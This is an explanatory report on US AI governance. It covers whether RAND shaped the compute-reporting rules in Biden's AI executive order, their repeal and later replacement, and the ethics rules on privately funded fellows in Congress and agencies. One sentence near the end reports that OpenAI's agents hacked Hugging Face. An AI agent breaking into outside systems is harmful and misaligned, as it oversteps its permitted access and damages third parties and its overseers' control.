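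A safe harbour protects people who disclose a problem from being punished for it. Without one, a company that finds a dangerous flaw may keep quiet for fear of lawsuits or regulators. Two parts of the order had related aims, but neither protected AI developers who admitted a fault. One set up a board of outside experts to advise Homeland Security on AI security and incident response, and the other created a programme for recording clinical errors caused by AI in health care. The order also stated in its final section that it created no right or benefit that anyone could enforce against the government, so it was an unlikely place for such protection.

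On gene synthesis, the order was closer to what Alstott wanted, but it relied mainly on the government's power as a funder. The White House science office had 180 days to write a framework that would "encourage" suppliers to screen both their customers and the sequences they ordered. Agencies that fund life-science research then had another 180 days to make buying from compliant suppliers a condition of funding. Homeland Security was to stress-test the screening. A supplier with no federally funded customers could ignore the framework, and so could a buyer using private money. Alstott wanted rules for everyone, including laboratories that customers operate over the internet and companies that sell benchtop synthesisers.

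### Comparing the cluster thresholds

The first recommendation and section 4.2 both covered large clusters, but Alstott counted chips while the order counted operations per second. He did not say how fast the chips were. The leading AI chips of 2023 managed roughly 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so 10,000 of them would do

10,000 × 10^15 = 10^19 operations a second,

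a tenth of the order's threshold.

Lower-precision arithmetic narrows the gap. Halving the bits used to store each number roughly doubles a chip's speed, because the chip can process more numbers at once. At 8-bit precision, 10,000 chips would do about 2 × 10^19 operations a second, or a fifth of the order's threshold. The order did not specify a precision, so the owner of a cluster would have had to report it once it contained between 50,000 and 100,000 of these chips, depending on which precision the government chose to count. Alstott's threshold would match the order's only if each chip could do 10^16 operations a second.

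A company with 10,000 chips would need about 116 days at full speed to reach 10^26 operations at 16-bit precision, or 58 days at 8-bit. Alstott's threshold would therefore have covered companies that needed several months to train a frontier model, while the order's covered only those that could do it in weeks. Anyone who copied the cluster rule from his testimony would have had to raise its threshold at least fivefold.

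### Why similar text does not prove authorship

The closest match in Cruz's comparison is the figure of 10^26 operations, which appears in both documents. Alstott described it as "several times larger than any AI system made before". If so, the largest system had used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and 10^26 was the first power of ten above every existing model. An official who wanted to exempt current models, cover the next generation and use a round number could have chosen it without RAND's help.

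The more likely another drafter was to choose 10^26, the less its appearance in the order proves about RAND's authorship. Suppose, using invented percentages, that there was a 90% chance the order would contain 10^26 if RAND drafted the thresholds. If another drafter had a 50% chance of choosing the same figure, the match multiplies the odds of RAND's authorship by 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8, so someone who began at even odds should then be about 64% confident. If another drafter had only a 5% chance, the multiplier would be 18 and the confidence about 95%. Cruz therefore needed evidence that 10^26 was an unusual choice, but he offered none.

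Alstott's testimony also omits much of section 4.2, including the separate threshold for biological models, the networking condition, the figure of 10^20 operations a second and the Defense Production Act. These details could have come from RAND privately or from government engineers and lawyers.

The White House may also have influenced RAND. Alstott had been a director at the National Security Council before he joined RAND, and RAND says its researchers were answering officials' requests about the order. By September he may have known what the White House was considering and recommended measures he expected it to welcome. Because the order contained more than a hundred tasks, it was probably well advanced by then, so officials are unlikely to have first heard these ideas in his public testimony.

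Several of the ideas had other sources. The customer checks for cloud services built on an executive order that Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, and Biden's order borrowed that order's definitions of foreign customers and cloud products. The gene synthesis framework was to use "existing United States Government guidance", so the government had a policy on the subject before Alstott spoke. Nevo told VentureBeat that the provisions on securing model weights came from voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to the White House months before RAND's report on the subject. Those commitments could explain why officials cared about protecting weights, but section 4.2, unlike the commitments, was compulsory.

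The case for RAND's influence is stronger on computing hardware. In March 2023, more than seven months before Biden signed the order, Matheny proposed tracking AI hardware, including "what it is being used for". Alstott said that his own testimony built on earlier testimony by Matheny. RAND had therefore been publicly recommending something like the cluster rule before the order, though others may have proposed it too.

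The White House also had staff who already thought along these lines. Records obtained by the Washington Examiner show that Matheny, while he worked there, hired Ben Buchanan from CSET and asked him to help craft the administration's AI policies. Buchanan went on to help restrict exports of advanced chips to China, so he probably did not need RAND to explain that governments can use computing hardware to keep track of AI. The records concern his hiring and do not identify who drafted section 4.2.

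Buchanan's career makes it easier to explain the rules without RAND having written them, but it does not help Open Philanthropy much. If Buchanan and his colleagues came up with the rules themselves, critics could still argue that the foundation had influenced them through CSET, another of its grantees. In his letter, Cruz treated RAND's authorship and the foundation's influence as one question, but they are separate.

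Looser comparisons are even weaker evidence. Fox News wrote that the order "mirrored many effective altruist goals", citing as its example a statement that society must reduce AI's substantial risks in order to enjoy its benefits. Most people who support any AI regulation would agree with that, including critics of effective altruism such as Deborah Raji.

On this evidence, RAND very likely contributed text or detailed recommendations to section 4, and its influence is most plausible in the cluster rule. The documents do not support claims that RAND wrote the section as issued or that the White House adopted its programme.

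### Repeal

The rules lasted less than 15 months. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have required regular reports, but it had not finalized the regulation when Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and rescinded Biden's executive order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says Trump did this through Executive Order 14148, a general list of rescissions. Fox News attributes the rescission to a separate AI order that he signed three days later.

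That later order described Biden's requirements as "unnecessarily burdensome" and likely to stifle innovation and threaten American leadership, according to Fortune (2025). These reasons did not depend on who had written the rules.

In the same order, Trump told his advisers to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under Biden's order, according to the copy published by CustomsMobile. The order that had called for the Commerce Department's proposal was no longer in force, and the department does not appear to have completed it. Congress had never written the reporting duty into law, so Trump could end it without a vote.

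### The voluntary approach and its exception

The government kept testing models under agreements with their developers. NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute, announced similar arrangements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to Fortune (2026).

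On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes it as part of a turn towards a "more cautious, custodial stance" after an initially permissive one. Under the order, the government asks developers to let it examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days. CNAS's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes this as a check before public release. The Congressional Research Service says it happens earlier, before a developer shares the model with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

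Biden's interim rules in section 4.2 used training compute to determine which models were covered. Under Trump's order, agencies decide which models count as "covered frontier models" by testing their cyber capabilities against a classified benchmark. This avoids the main weakness of a fixed compute threshold, but agencies cannot test a model until it works, and outsiders cannot check a classified benchmark.

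Section 4.2 of Biden's order compelled companies to provide information about their models, while Executive Order 14409 invites them to provide the models themselves. In that respect, the Trump administration's approach is closer to Alstott's third recommendation than Biden's was, except that companies can refuse. The Congressional Research Service warned that the arrangement would have gaps if major developers declined to take part, if agencies defined the covered models too narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks. It also noted that a federal store of sensitive details about models could attract attackers, a risk that Biden's reporting rules would also have created.

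In June 2026 the administration went beyond voluntary measures when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, and the company's Fable and Mythos models were taken down as a result. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that this was "effectively creating a licensing regime" that could eventually affect other companies. Alstott had recommended that the government be able to hold back an unsafe model. Section 4.2 had not given it that power, but Lutnick found it in export law.

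This episode is another reason not to infer authorship from similar policies. The administration had repealed Biden's order, and its officials would attack effective altruism by name that September, yet it adopted pre-release testing and then blocked access to particular models. Years of advocacy by RAND and others may have made those measures more familiar. But the administration also had its own motive, because it was dealing with models with advanced cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service has suggested that Congress consider whether to keep relying on voluntary cooperation or to require testing of some models before release.

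## Was it proper for outside groups to pay government AI staff?

Federal law and congressional rules allow outside groups to pay people who work in government, so the practice was not improper in itself. Critics had better grounds for two narrower complaints. The public often cannot find out who is paying, and a Senate conflict-of-interest rule, read strictly, would have kept many of the Horizon Institute's fellows from working on AI. Agencies and Congress have different rules, which press accounts of the dispute sometimes confuse.

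### Assignments to federal agencies

Cruz's complaint was about the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970. Under the Act, a university, a state government or an eligible nonprofit can lend an employee to a federal agency for up to two years, and the agency can extend the loan by two more. Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined how four agencies used the Act. *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) reports that these agencies brought in top scientists and professors to lead highly technical projects, though these people made up less than 1% of the agencies' civilian staff.

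Both the lending organisation and the employee have to qualify. One of a nonprofit's main functions must be to offer advice, research, education or similar services to governments or universities. eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* also requires the employee to have spent at least 90 days in a career position at the lending organisation. These conditions suit a university researcher better than a new Horizon fellow, because Horizon recruits fellows for a fixed term and trains them only briefly before a placement.

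In its *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the programme, also tells agencies not to offer these assignees permanent jobs or use the programme for career changes. This conflicts with Horizon's aim of helping people into lasting government careers. It is unclear which legal authority Horizon's agency fellows used, and agencies have alternatives to the IPA, such as hiring someone as a special government employee. If the fellow who researched export controls at the Commerce Department was on an IPA assignment, later offering him government work may have conflicted with OPM's guidance.

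The agency and the home employer negotiate who pays, and the agency may cover all, some or none of the cost. OPM advises that the organization that benefits more should pay more, unless it lacks the money. An agency that lets a nonprofit pay a full salary therefore implies that the nonprofit gains more from the assignment than the government does.

A criminal law, section 209 of Title 18, bars federal employees from accepting outside pay for their government work, and it also applies to people on assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA). Cusick (2006), who directed the Office of Government Ethics, wrote in *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Summary* that the organisations lending these employees can still pay them because Congress specifically authorised such payments in the IPA. That reasoning does not cover a donor who pays the employee directly. The legality of the payments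 could therefore depend on whether Dustin Moskovitz paid fellows himself or gave money to the organisation that paid them.

Section 208 bars assignees from working on matters that would directly affect their home employer's finances, unless the agency grants a waiver. Someone on loan from Georgetown could not recommend Georgetown for a research contract, for example. Academics on leave may still work on general policies that affect their university only as one of many. Cusick named the finances of the assignee, the employer and any organisation with which the assignee is negotiating for a job, but not those of the employer's donors.

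Adding donors to that list would do little to satisfy Open Philanthropy's critics, because section 208 covers only financial interests. Wanting stricter AI rules out of fear of a catastrophe does not give a foundation a financial interest in them, so the law does not cover the kind of influence that many of the critics were most worried about.

Assignees may lead projects and give work to federal staff, but they may not rate, discipline or reward them. OPM's reason was that such actions can create a conflict of interest, according to Federal Times' *Why aren't more agencies using the personnel mobility program* (2022). Title 5 of the U.S. Code, *Government Organization and Employees*, lets the agency and the home employer agree on who supervises the assignee.

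Each assignment needs a written agreement that states its goals, how the costs are split and which ethics laws apply. The agency decides how long to keep its copy and reports to OPM only if OPM asks. GAO found that OPM did not know how often agencies used the programme and recommended that OPM collect complete data, but OPM disagreed. In 2020 the Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general found that the agency could not accurately count its own employees on assignments. Even a complete agreement would name the home employer but not that employer's donors.

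### Fellows in Congress

The Washington Examiner reported that the IPA also lets nonprofits pay fellows in Congress, which is almost certainly wrong. The Act applies to federal agencies, and the U.S. Code lists which parts of the legislative branch count as agencies. The list includes the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office and the Botanic Garden, but not the House, the Senate or their members' offices. OPM can add "similar agencies", but a senator's personal office has little in common with those listed. Fellows in Congress come under House and Senate ethics rules instead.

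The House generally bans private money for official work. The House Ethics Committee's *Guidance on Intern, Volunteer, and Fellow Programs* (2022) recounts that a House commission recommended a "wall" between official and private funds in 1977. The House made an exception for fellowships that mainly educate the fellow and give no undue advantage to special interests. Members may not give fellows duties that would benefit the sponsor, directly or indirectly, except by broadening the fellow's knowledge. The House Ethics Committee's *Volunteers, Interns, Fellows, and Detailees* (2022) gives the example of a drug company scientist whose employer keeps paying her while she works for the Science Committee. The Science Committee may accept her help if she does not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company.

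The House has trouble enforcing its rules on fellows. Its ethics committee acknowledges that those rules technically cannot bind people who are not House employees. The House also kept no records of its fellows when the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), the watchdog where Tim Stretton works, looked for them in 2016.

The Senate requires more disclosure. Under Rule 41 in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, if an outside source pays someone working for the Senate for more than four weeks, that person's supervisor must report who pays them and how much. The supervisor files these public reports when the work starts, every quarter, and when it ends. Full-time fellows who stay more than 90 days must also agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct.

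The Senate's conflict rule is also stricter than section 208. According to the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*, a fellow whose pay comes mainly from one company, individual or industry "may not work on issues related to the interest" of that funder. The committee elsewhere in the guidance applies the ban to the interests of any "outside entity" that funds a fellowship. It does not say whether "interest" means only a financial stake or also includes policy goals. If it includes policy goals, Stretton's objection to Horizon largely applied an existing Senate rule.

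### Horizon's money and placements

Open Philanthropy's initial $2.9 million supported the 2022 cohort. Horizon then spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. At that rate, the $11.8 million that Good Ventures gave in 2023 would have lasted more than four years. The Washington Examiner reports that the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money from wealthy people in the technology industry, has given Horizon millions more.

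Horizon's fellows have worked in the White House, the Defense and Commerce Departments, and congressional offices of both parties. Others have gone to think tanks as different as RAND and the conservative Heritage Foundation. The programme kept growing after the press reports and Cruz's letters. Longterm Wiki quotes Horizon as calling its 2025 cohort of 27 fellows its largest yet. The *2026 Horizon Fellowship* notice on an effective altruism website gave a total of more than 85 fellows and alumni. In July 2026 Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) was inviting students to apply for the 2027 cohort.

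How the Senate's conflict rule applies to these fellows depends partly on who counts as their funder. Horizon pays them and takes no policy positions, so if Horizon is the funder, they have little work to avoid. But nearly all of Horizon's known funding for 2023 came from Good Ventures, one of whose main causes is reducing the risks of AI. If the Senate treated Good Ventures as the funder and counted policy goals as interests, Horizon's AI fellows could not have worked on AI there. The argument for treating Horizon's backer as the funder is strongest for the 2022 cohort, because Open Philanthropy funded the programme and gave it its name.

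The Senate has usually been more relaxed about this in practice. Senate Ethics Committee guidance (2021) includes in its definition of a fellow someone on a fellowship from an outside body such as "a foundation". The strict reading would leave many foundation-funded fellows with little to do. The supervising senator decides whether a programme is mainly educational and watches for conflicts of interest, but also benefits from the free help, which is a reason to doubt that the strict reading would often prevail.

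### Cruz's letters to four agencies

On 1 July 2024 Cruz sent nearly identical letters to the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the National Science Foundation and the Transportation Department. In the Commerce letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, he noted that the White House said agencies had finished all the AI order's 180-day tasks but had hired only 150 people into AI roles. He asked who had done the work and suggested that "the answer may be" staff on IPA assignments.

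This was a guess, since Cruz's letter mentions other ways agencies could have met the deadlines, such as pausing other projects or giving existing employees more duties. The argument is especially weak for the FTC, because Cruz acknowledged in a footnote that the order only encouraged independent agencies to act and gave them no deadlines.

Cruz's argument about transparency was stronger. He cited GAO's report that agencies do not have to report IPA assignments to OPM, although he left out that OPM can ask for reports. The Commerce Department was requesting 39 more positions for AI work, and Congress could not easily judge that request without knowing how many people the department already had. In the letter that the Senate Commerce Committee released, Cruz also wrote that the National Science Foundation's budget request sought money to help support 1,630 IPA positions but did not disclose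 where these people came from or what they would work on.

Cruz asked each agency for

- a list of everyone there on an IPA assignment or in a similar programme, with their titles, offices, duties and written agreements;
- the number of people it had hired for AI work since October 2023, and what they did;
- the number of existing employees to whom it had given AI work, either on top of their other duties or full-time.

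The agreements would have shown who employed each person and how the parties split the cost. But Cruz did not ask who funded the employers, so even complete answers might not have shown whether Moskovitz's money was involved. Axios reported on the letters before the 15 July deadline and mentioned no replies. The Washington Examiner quoted the letters in 2026 without mentioning an answer, and it is unclear what the agencies told Cruz.

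Cruz's most specific charge came from a March 2024 New York Post article. He wrote that Moskovitz was using the IPA to pay "his fellows" at the National Security Council and the Defense and Commerce Departments. The placements are plausible, since the Washington Examiner later reported Horizon fellows at both departments and in the White House. Most of Horizon's known money in 2023 also came originally from Moskovitz and his wife. But their foundation gave the money to Horizon, and Horizon paid the fellows. Calling them "his" also implies that he chose them, though Open Philanthropy's spokesman had denied that the foundation did. Cruz offered no evidence of his own that Moskovitz paid anyone directly or that these placements used the IPA.

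Cruz then concluded that "large AI technology companies" were influencing policy from the inside. His press release, on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, put this more strongly, calling the fellows "Big-Tech funded". The two funders he named were individuals, Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Cruz did not show that Facebook or Google had paid for any of the posts. He also named two officials who had once worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their past jobs may be a reason to check for conflicts of interest, but they do not show that the companies were still paying them.

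### Ben Buchanan's assignment

The best-documented case is Ben Buchanan's. Jason Matheny brought him into the Biden White House from CSET, a Georgetown think tank. The Washington Examiner obtained the records under the Freedom of Information Act and reported on them in April 2026. Buchanan was on an Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) assignment, under which Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month.

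Taxpayers paid for Buchanan's work. His link to Open Philanthropy was through his employer, CSET, which had received nearly all of its funding from the organization. His case is therefore a poor example of what Cruz described, a billionaire supplying an agency with free staff. If every assignment were funded this way, the objection to private salaries would largely disappear.

Advisers on IPA assignments could still depend indirectly on a donor. They normally expect to return to their old jobs, so those whose research centre relies on one donor have a reason not to upset it. Section 208 would have restricted Buchanan's work on matters affecting Georgetown's finances, but not his work on policies merely because Open Philanthropy favoured them. There is no evidence that this dependence influenced his advice.

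Matheny's role deserves as much attention as Buchanan's, because Matheny was recruiting from the think tank he had founded. Officials often hire people they already know and trust, and Buchanan was an expert in the subject. But when officials from a small field hire their former colleagues, the government may hear a narrower range of views, regardless of who pays their salaries.

Buchanan told the newspaper that he had taken leave from his professorship and had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules". He said that Congress had passed the Act to bring technical academics into government, and that both Biden and Trump had used it to hire AI experts. The records support his account of how he was hired and paid, but they do not show whether he withdrew from any decisions.

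### Would the same standard bar other fellowships?

POGO was criticising congressional fellowships years before Horizon existed, so it had not invented Stretton's standard specifically for effective altruists. POGO's *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress* drew on 2,014 Senate reports on file in April 2016. About 27% did not name the source of the fellow's pay, and 24% omitted the amount. Several of the paper's examples involved more direct conflicts than anything known about Horizon.

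| Senate office | Who paid the fellow | Overlap with the payer's interests |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Reid, for almost four years from 2001 | IEEE-USA, an engineers' organisation; $120,000 a year | The fellow worked on an energy bill that resembled IEEE-USA's policy positions |
| Bob Casey, 2014–15 | IEEE-USA | The fellow promoted charging stations and biofuels, which IEEE-USA had recommended |
| Energy and Natural Resources Committee, 2015–16 | Sandia National Laboratories; $124,000 | The committee oversees the national laboratories, and the fellow worked on a bill that affected them |
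| Lamar Alexander, 2015 | UT-Battelle, which runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory; $168,000 | Alexander helped the laboratories win an exemption from a law on technology spending |

Alexander also led the subcommittee that sets Oak Ridge's budget. UT-Battelle had a clear financial interest in his work, which makes this case worse than a foundation paying for an expert on a danger it fears. But POGO could not show that the fellow had worked on the exemption, so the evidence has the same gap as the claims about Horizon. A spokesman for Sandia said its fellows never worked on issues affecting the laboratories.

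The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs a fellowship closer to Horizon's. It helps scientists find places in Congress, while groups such as the American Chemical Society and the American Psychological Association select and pay for many of them. Its director told POGO that fellows "have to be free agents" and that sponsors could not dictate their work. A ban on fellows working in any area where their sponsor has policy goals could keep a psychologist sponsored by the American Psychological Association from working on mental health bills. TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices, would face the same difficulty whenever its donors had views on technology policy.

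An intermediary can also hide the funder of an AAAS fellow. One fellow in Senator Jon Tester's office named AAAS as his source of pay, although IEEE-USA was his sponsor. A Horizon fellow could correctly name Horizon on the same form, and readers would learn nothing about Good Ventures. It is fair to worry more about Horizon, even under a standard that allows both programmes, because it depended heavily on one donor in 2023, whereas AAAS draws on many sponsors with different interests.

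Eric Schmidt's funding of White House science staff is a closer parallel in the executive branch. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), an article for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, summarises Politico's reporting. Schmidt's philanthropic organisation had indirectly paid an official in the White House science office who later became the office's chief of staff, and others had similar arrangements. The office's lawyers urged another staff member to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt funded. Schmidt also had money in several AI companies, including a defence contractor, so his financial interest was easier to see than a foundation's.

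Winters and Cruz both objected to the private funding but disagreed about which policies it had produced. Winters thought Schmidt's influence helped put AI development ahead of civil rights, while Cruz linked the same funding to what he considered an overly aggressive campaign against algorithmic discrimination.

### Disclosure, recusal and public funding

POGO proposed that the House start requiring disclosure of congressional fellowships, that the Senate enforce its own disclosure rule and train offices to follow it, and that both put the reports online. It did not want to abolish the fellowships. At the time, people had to visit an office in Washington to read the Senate's forms. For the executive branch, GAO proposed that OPM collect complete data, which would at least show how many people agencies borrow. These changes are the easiest to defend because they would not keep any expert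 out of government.

None of them would necessarily reveal a donor behind an intermediary such as Horizon unless the forms also required the name of whoever provides most of the sponsor's money. Donor-advised funds could still conceal some names, though sponsors could be required to disclose the donors they know.

Recusal, or staying out of matters where one has a conflict, is harder to apply to a policy interest. POGO itself asked why an office would want an expert who could not work on policy in their own field. It answered that conflicts tend to produce policy that benefits powerful interests at taxpayers' expense. That is a good reason to keep a laboratory's employee away from the laboratory's budget, but a weaker reason to keep Horizon's AI fellows away from all AI policy. A narrower rule could bar fellows from matters affecting their main donor's investments or grantees, and from bills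 the donor is lobbying for. Fellows could still do most of their work under this rule, but they could also still bring the donor's general outlook to it.

Winters wanted Congress and the agencies to pay for their own capacity to oversee AI so they would not have to rely on outside groups with conflicts of interest. Horizon's director also thought the government needed permanent expertise of its own. A former congressional researcher quoted by POGO said Congress had instead cut its research and analytical support staff by about a third over 40 years. Public salaries would end the dependence on donors for pay, but Buchanan's case suggests the dispute would continue. Critics objected to where he had come from even though the government paid his salary.

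## Did the funder or AI companies stand to gain?

Dustin Moskovitz owned part of Anthropic when Biden signed the executive order, so he stood to gain from any policy that made the company more valuable. The compute reporting rules were unlikely to do that, because they put a new duty on the largest developers but not on most of their smaller rivals. Ted Cruz disagreed, writing in a September 2024 letter to RAND, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, that the order would "protect powerful and established AI companies". He cited ties between RAND, Open Philanthropy and the companies, but only some ties of this kind could have made anyone money.

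### Who could have profited

Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021 in its first funding round, led by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Washington Examiner describes Moskovitz as a major investor, though the amount he invested is not public. He invested as an individual, so any profit would have been his. The Examiner noted that the round came at about the time Jason Matheny and Ben Buchanan entered the White House, but the timing means little because Anthropic was a new company without a product.

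Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017, when OpenAI was what the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025) called "a little-known nonprofit research lab". A grant buys no shares, so the foundation earned nothing when OpenAI became one of the world's most valuable companies. It did gain influence through Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who joined OpenAI's board and stayed until 2021.

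Karnofsky also had a close personal tie to Anthropic, which Cruz's letter left out. He is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's co-founder and president, and he remained a senior figure at the foundation until 2024. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. That 80% was worth $112 billion at the November 2026 IPO price, which puts their total holding at about $140 billion. If they held equal amounts, each had about $20 billion and would keep about $4 billion after the pledge. Nobody could have counted on such sums in 2023, but Karnofsky's household had a large interest in Anthropic's success.

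Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended the 2023 gifts to RAND, was on Anthropic's board at the time of the October gift and stayed until May 2024. It isn't publicly known whether he held shares in the company. Even if he didn't, he had legal duties to Anthropic as a director, which is awkward for someone who funds research on how to regulate it.

Cruz gave more weight to Matheny's position, writing that he was one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission. Anthropic says Matheny had left the trust in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest over policy, so Cruz's information was nine months out of date. But Matheny had been a trustee when Biden signed the order. Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that the trust will have the authority to appoint most of Anthropic's directors, but Anthropic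 describes the trustees as financially disinterested. Matheny therefore had some power over the company but no share in its profits.

Tasha McCauley, an adjunct researcher at RAND, sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. OpenAI said that its independent directors held no equity, so she could not have profited from a rise in its value. She and other directors fired Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, 18 days after Biden signed the order. Someone trying to protect OpenAI's share price would hardly have voted to fire him. Stokel-Walker describes how an employee revolt and pressure from investors brought Altman back four days later, after which most of the directors who had removed him left. In May 2024 McCauley and Helen Toner of CSET, another former director, argued publicly that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves. Cruz cited a news report on their warning in a footnote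 to his letter.

Cruz also called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", which was wrong, since most of its money came from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune.

### A donor who was giving his money away

Moskovitz and Cari Tuna were giving their fortune away, which counts against the charge of greed. They signed the Giving Pledge in 2010, promising to donate at least half of it. Tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* show that neither takes a salary from the foundation. It received $1.91 billion in contributions in the year to June 2023 and $801 million in the year to June 2024, almost all of it presumably from the couple. The total of $2.7 billion is more than five times the reported value of Moskovitz's Anthropic stake in 2025. It would have made little sense for him to distort federal policy to raise the value of that stake while giving away several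 times as much.

Tuna gave the Associated Press a different explanation for the foundation's choice of risks, saying that bias and job disruption deserved attention but that "our comparative advantage" lay in making increasingly capable systems safe. The foundation has given more than $580 million to build a field of researchers on catastrophic AI risk, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. It began this funding when few others were interested and long before anyone could have expected it to help Anthropic, which was founded in 2021.

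This is good evidence about motive, but Tim Stretton's conflict-of-interest rule does not depend on motive. A donor can also want a company to succeed for reasons other than money. Someone who believes Anthropic is more careful than its rivals might favour policies that help it win, even after selling their shares.

Many people who worry about AI no longer trust Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who said that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". More than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters on the day it went public. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company was trying to create a "race to the top on safety". The opposition to Anthropic is evidence against the idea that the whole safety movement works on its behalf, though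 it came three years after the events Cruz was investigating.

### The transfer of the Anthropic stake

In 2025 Moskovitz gave up his Anthropic shares, by then reportedly worth about $500 million. The Washington Examiner reports that he transferred them to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) describes the recipient as a "nonprofit vehicle" that would reinvest the returns. Apart from any tax benefit, Moskovitz can no longer profit personally if the shares rise.

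No reliable figure for the stake's present value is public. A rough range can be worked out from Anthropic's total value, which Nolan put at about $1.76 trillion after the first day of trading and closer to $1 trillion by late November 2026. The uncertain part is the date of the $500 million estimate:

- Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025. If the estimate dates from then, the stake was about 0.8% of the company and would be worth $8.1 billion at a total value of $1 trillion.
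- They valued it at $183 billion that September. On that basis the stake was about 0.27% and would now be worth $2.7 billion.

Both results are too high to the extent that Anthropic has since issued new shares, which shrinks existing shareholders' percentages. They also assume that the charity has sold nothing.

Even the lower figure would matter to the foundation's budget. Coacci reports that the couple had put about $10 billion into Good Ventures by November 2025. If that includes the stake and the other $9.5 billion has not changed, Anthropic shares would now make up between a fifth and almost half of the total. A fall in the share price would reduce grants for malaria, farm animals and AI safety. The staff would not lose money personally, but they would know that harsh rules for Anthropic could shrink the budget for everything else they cared about.

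Future donors could add to this dependence. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic executives and likely to be one of the two main channels for new AI fortunes. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said it was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that he had "basically no idea" how much Anthropic's people would give. They have their own priorities, and Pollard reports that many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. But the value of pledged donations already depends on Anthropic's valuation. The co-founders' $112 billion pledge would be worth about $75 billion if the company were valued at $1 trillion instead of the $1.5 trillion at which it went public.

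Stan (2026) concludes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of leading AI companies is becoming "a derivative" of their valuations. Stan's example is Redwood Research, a nonprofit that received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. OpenAI brought in Redwood to help investigate how its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in July 2026. A group supported by a funder with a stake in Anthropic was therefore examining Anthropic's main rival. OpenAI chose Redwood itself, which suggests it was not very worried about bias. A harder test of independence would be for a Coefficient grantee to investigate Anthropic and publish something that hurt its share price.

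Berger defended the funding by arguing that philanthropy has to pay for this work until governments catch up. That is a fair argument, but it would be stronger if the charity sold its Anthropic shares and bought a broad mix of investments.

### Did the reporting rules protect incumbents?

A rule that costs large companies money can still help them if it costs their competitors more. Reporting takes a roughly fixed amount of work, so it is a greater burden for smaller companies. Training a model with 10^26 operations, the executive order's threshold for most models, takes about 69 million chip-hours if each chip manages 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of full speed. At an assumed $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million. If the reports needed ten full-time staff at $300,000 each, the company would pay $3 million a year, or about 2% of the cost of the training run. A start-up using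 10^24 operations would spend only $1.4 million on training, so the same staff would cost about twice as much as its training run.

Requiring everyone to report would have protected incumbents quite well, but the threshold prevented this by exempting start-ups. The Commerce Department estimated in its September 2024 proposal that no more than 15 companies exceeded the limits for models or computing clusters.

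Public estimates suggest that no model had crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 operations and that Google's Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023, used about 5 × 10^25. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 for the largest version of Llama 3.1 in July 2024. The first model Epoch placed clearly above the threshold was Grok 3, with more than 4 × 10^26. Elon Musk's xAI released it in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order. Later frontier models are probably above the threshold too, though most developers no longer publish their figures.

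Companies had to report on models while still training them, so xAI probably had to give the government information about Grok 3 in late 2024. The company was founded only in 2023, so the rule did apply to a newcomer, though one with billions of dollars and a huge data centre.

The separate threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower and could affect much smaller companies. In June 2024, EvolutionaryScale, a start-up with $142 million in funding, announced ESM3, a protein model trained with about 10^24 operations, ten times the biological threshold. This is the best example of the rules burdening a small developer, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was selling a rival protein model at the time.

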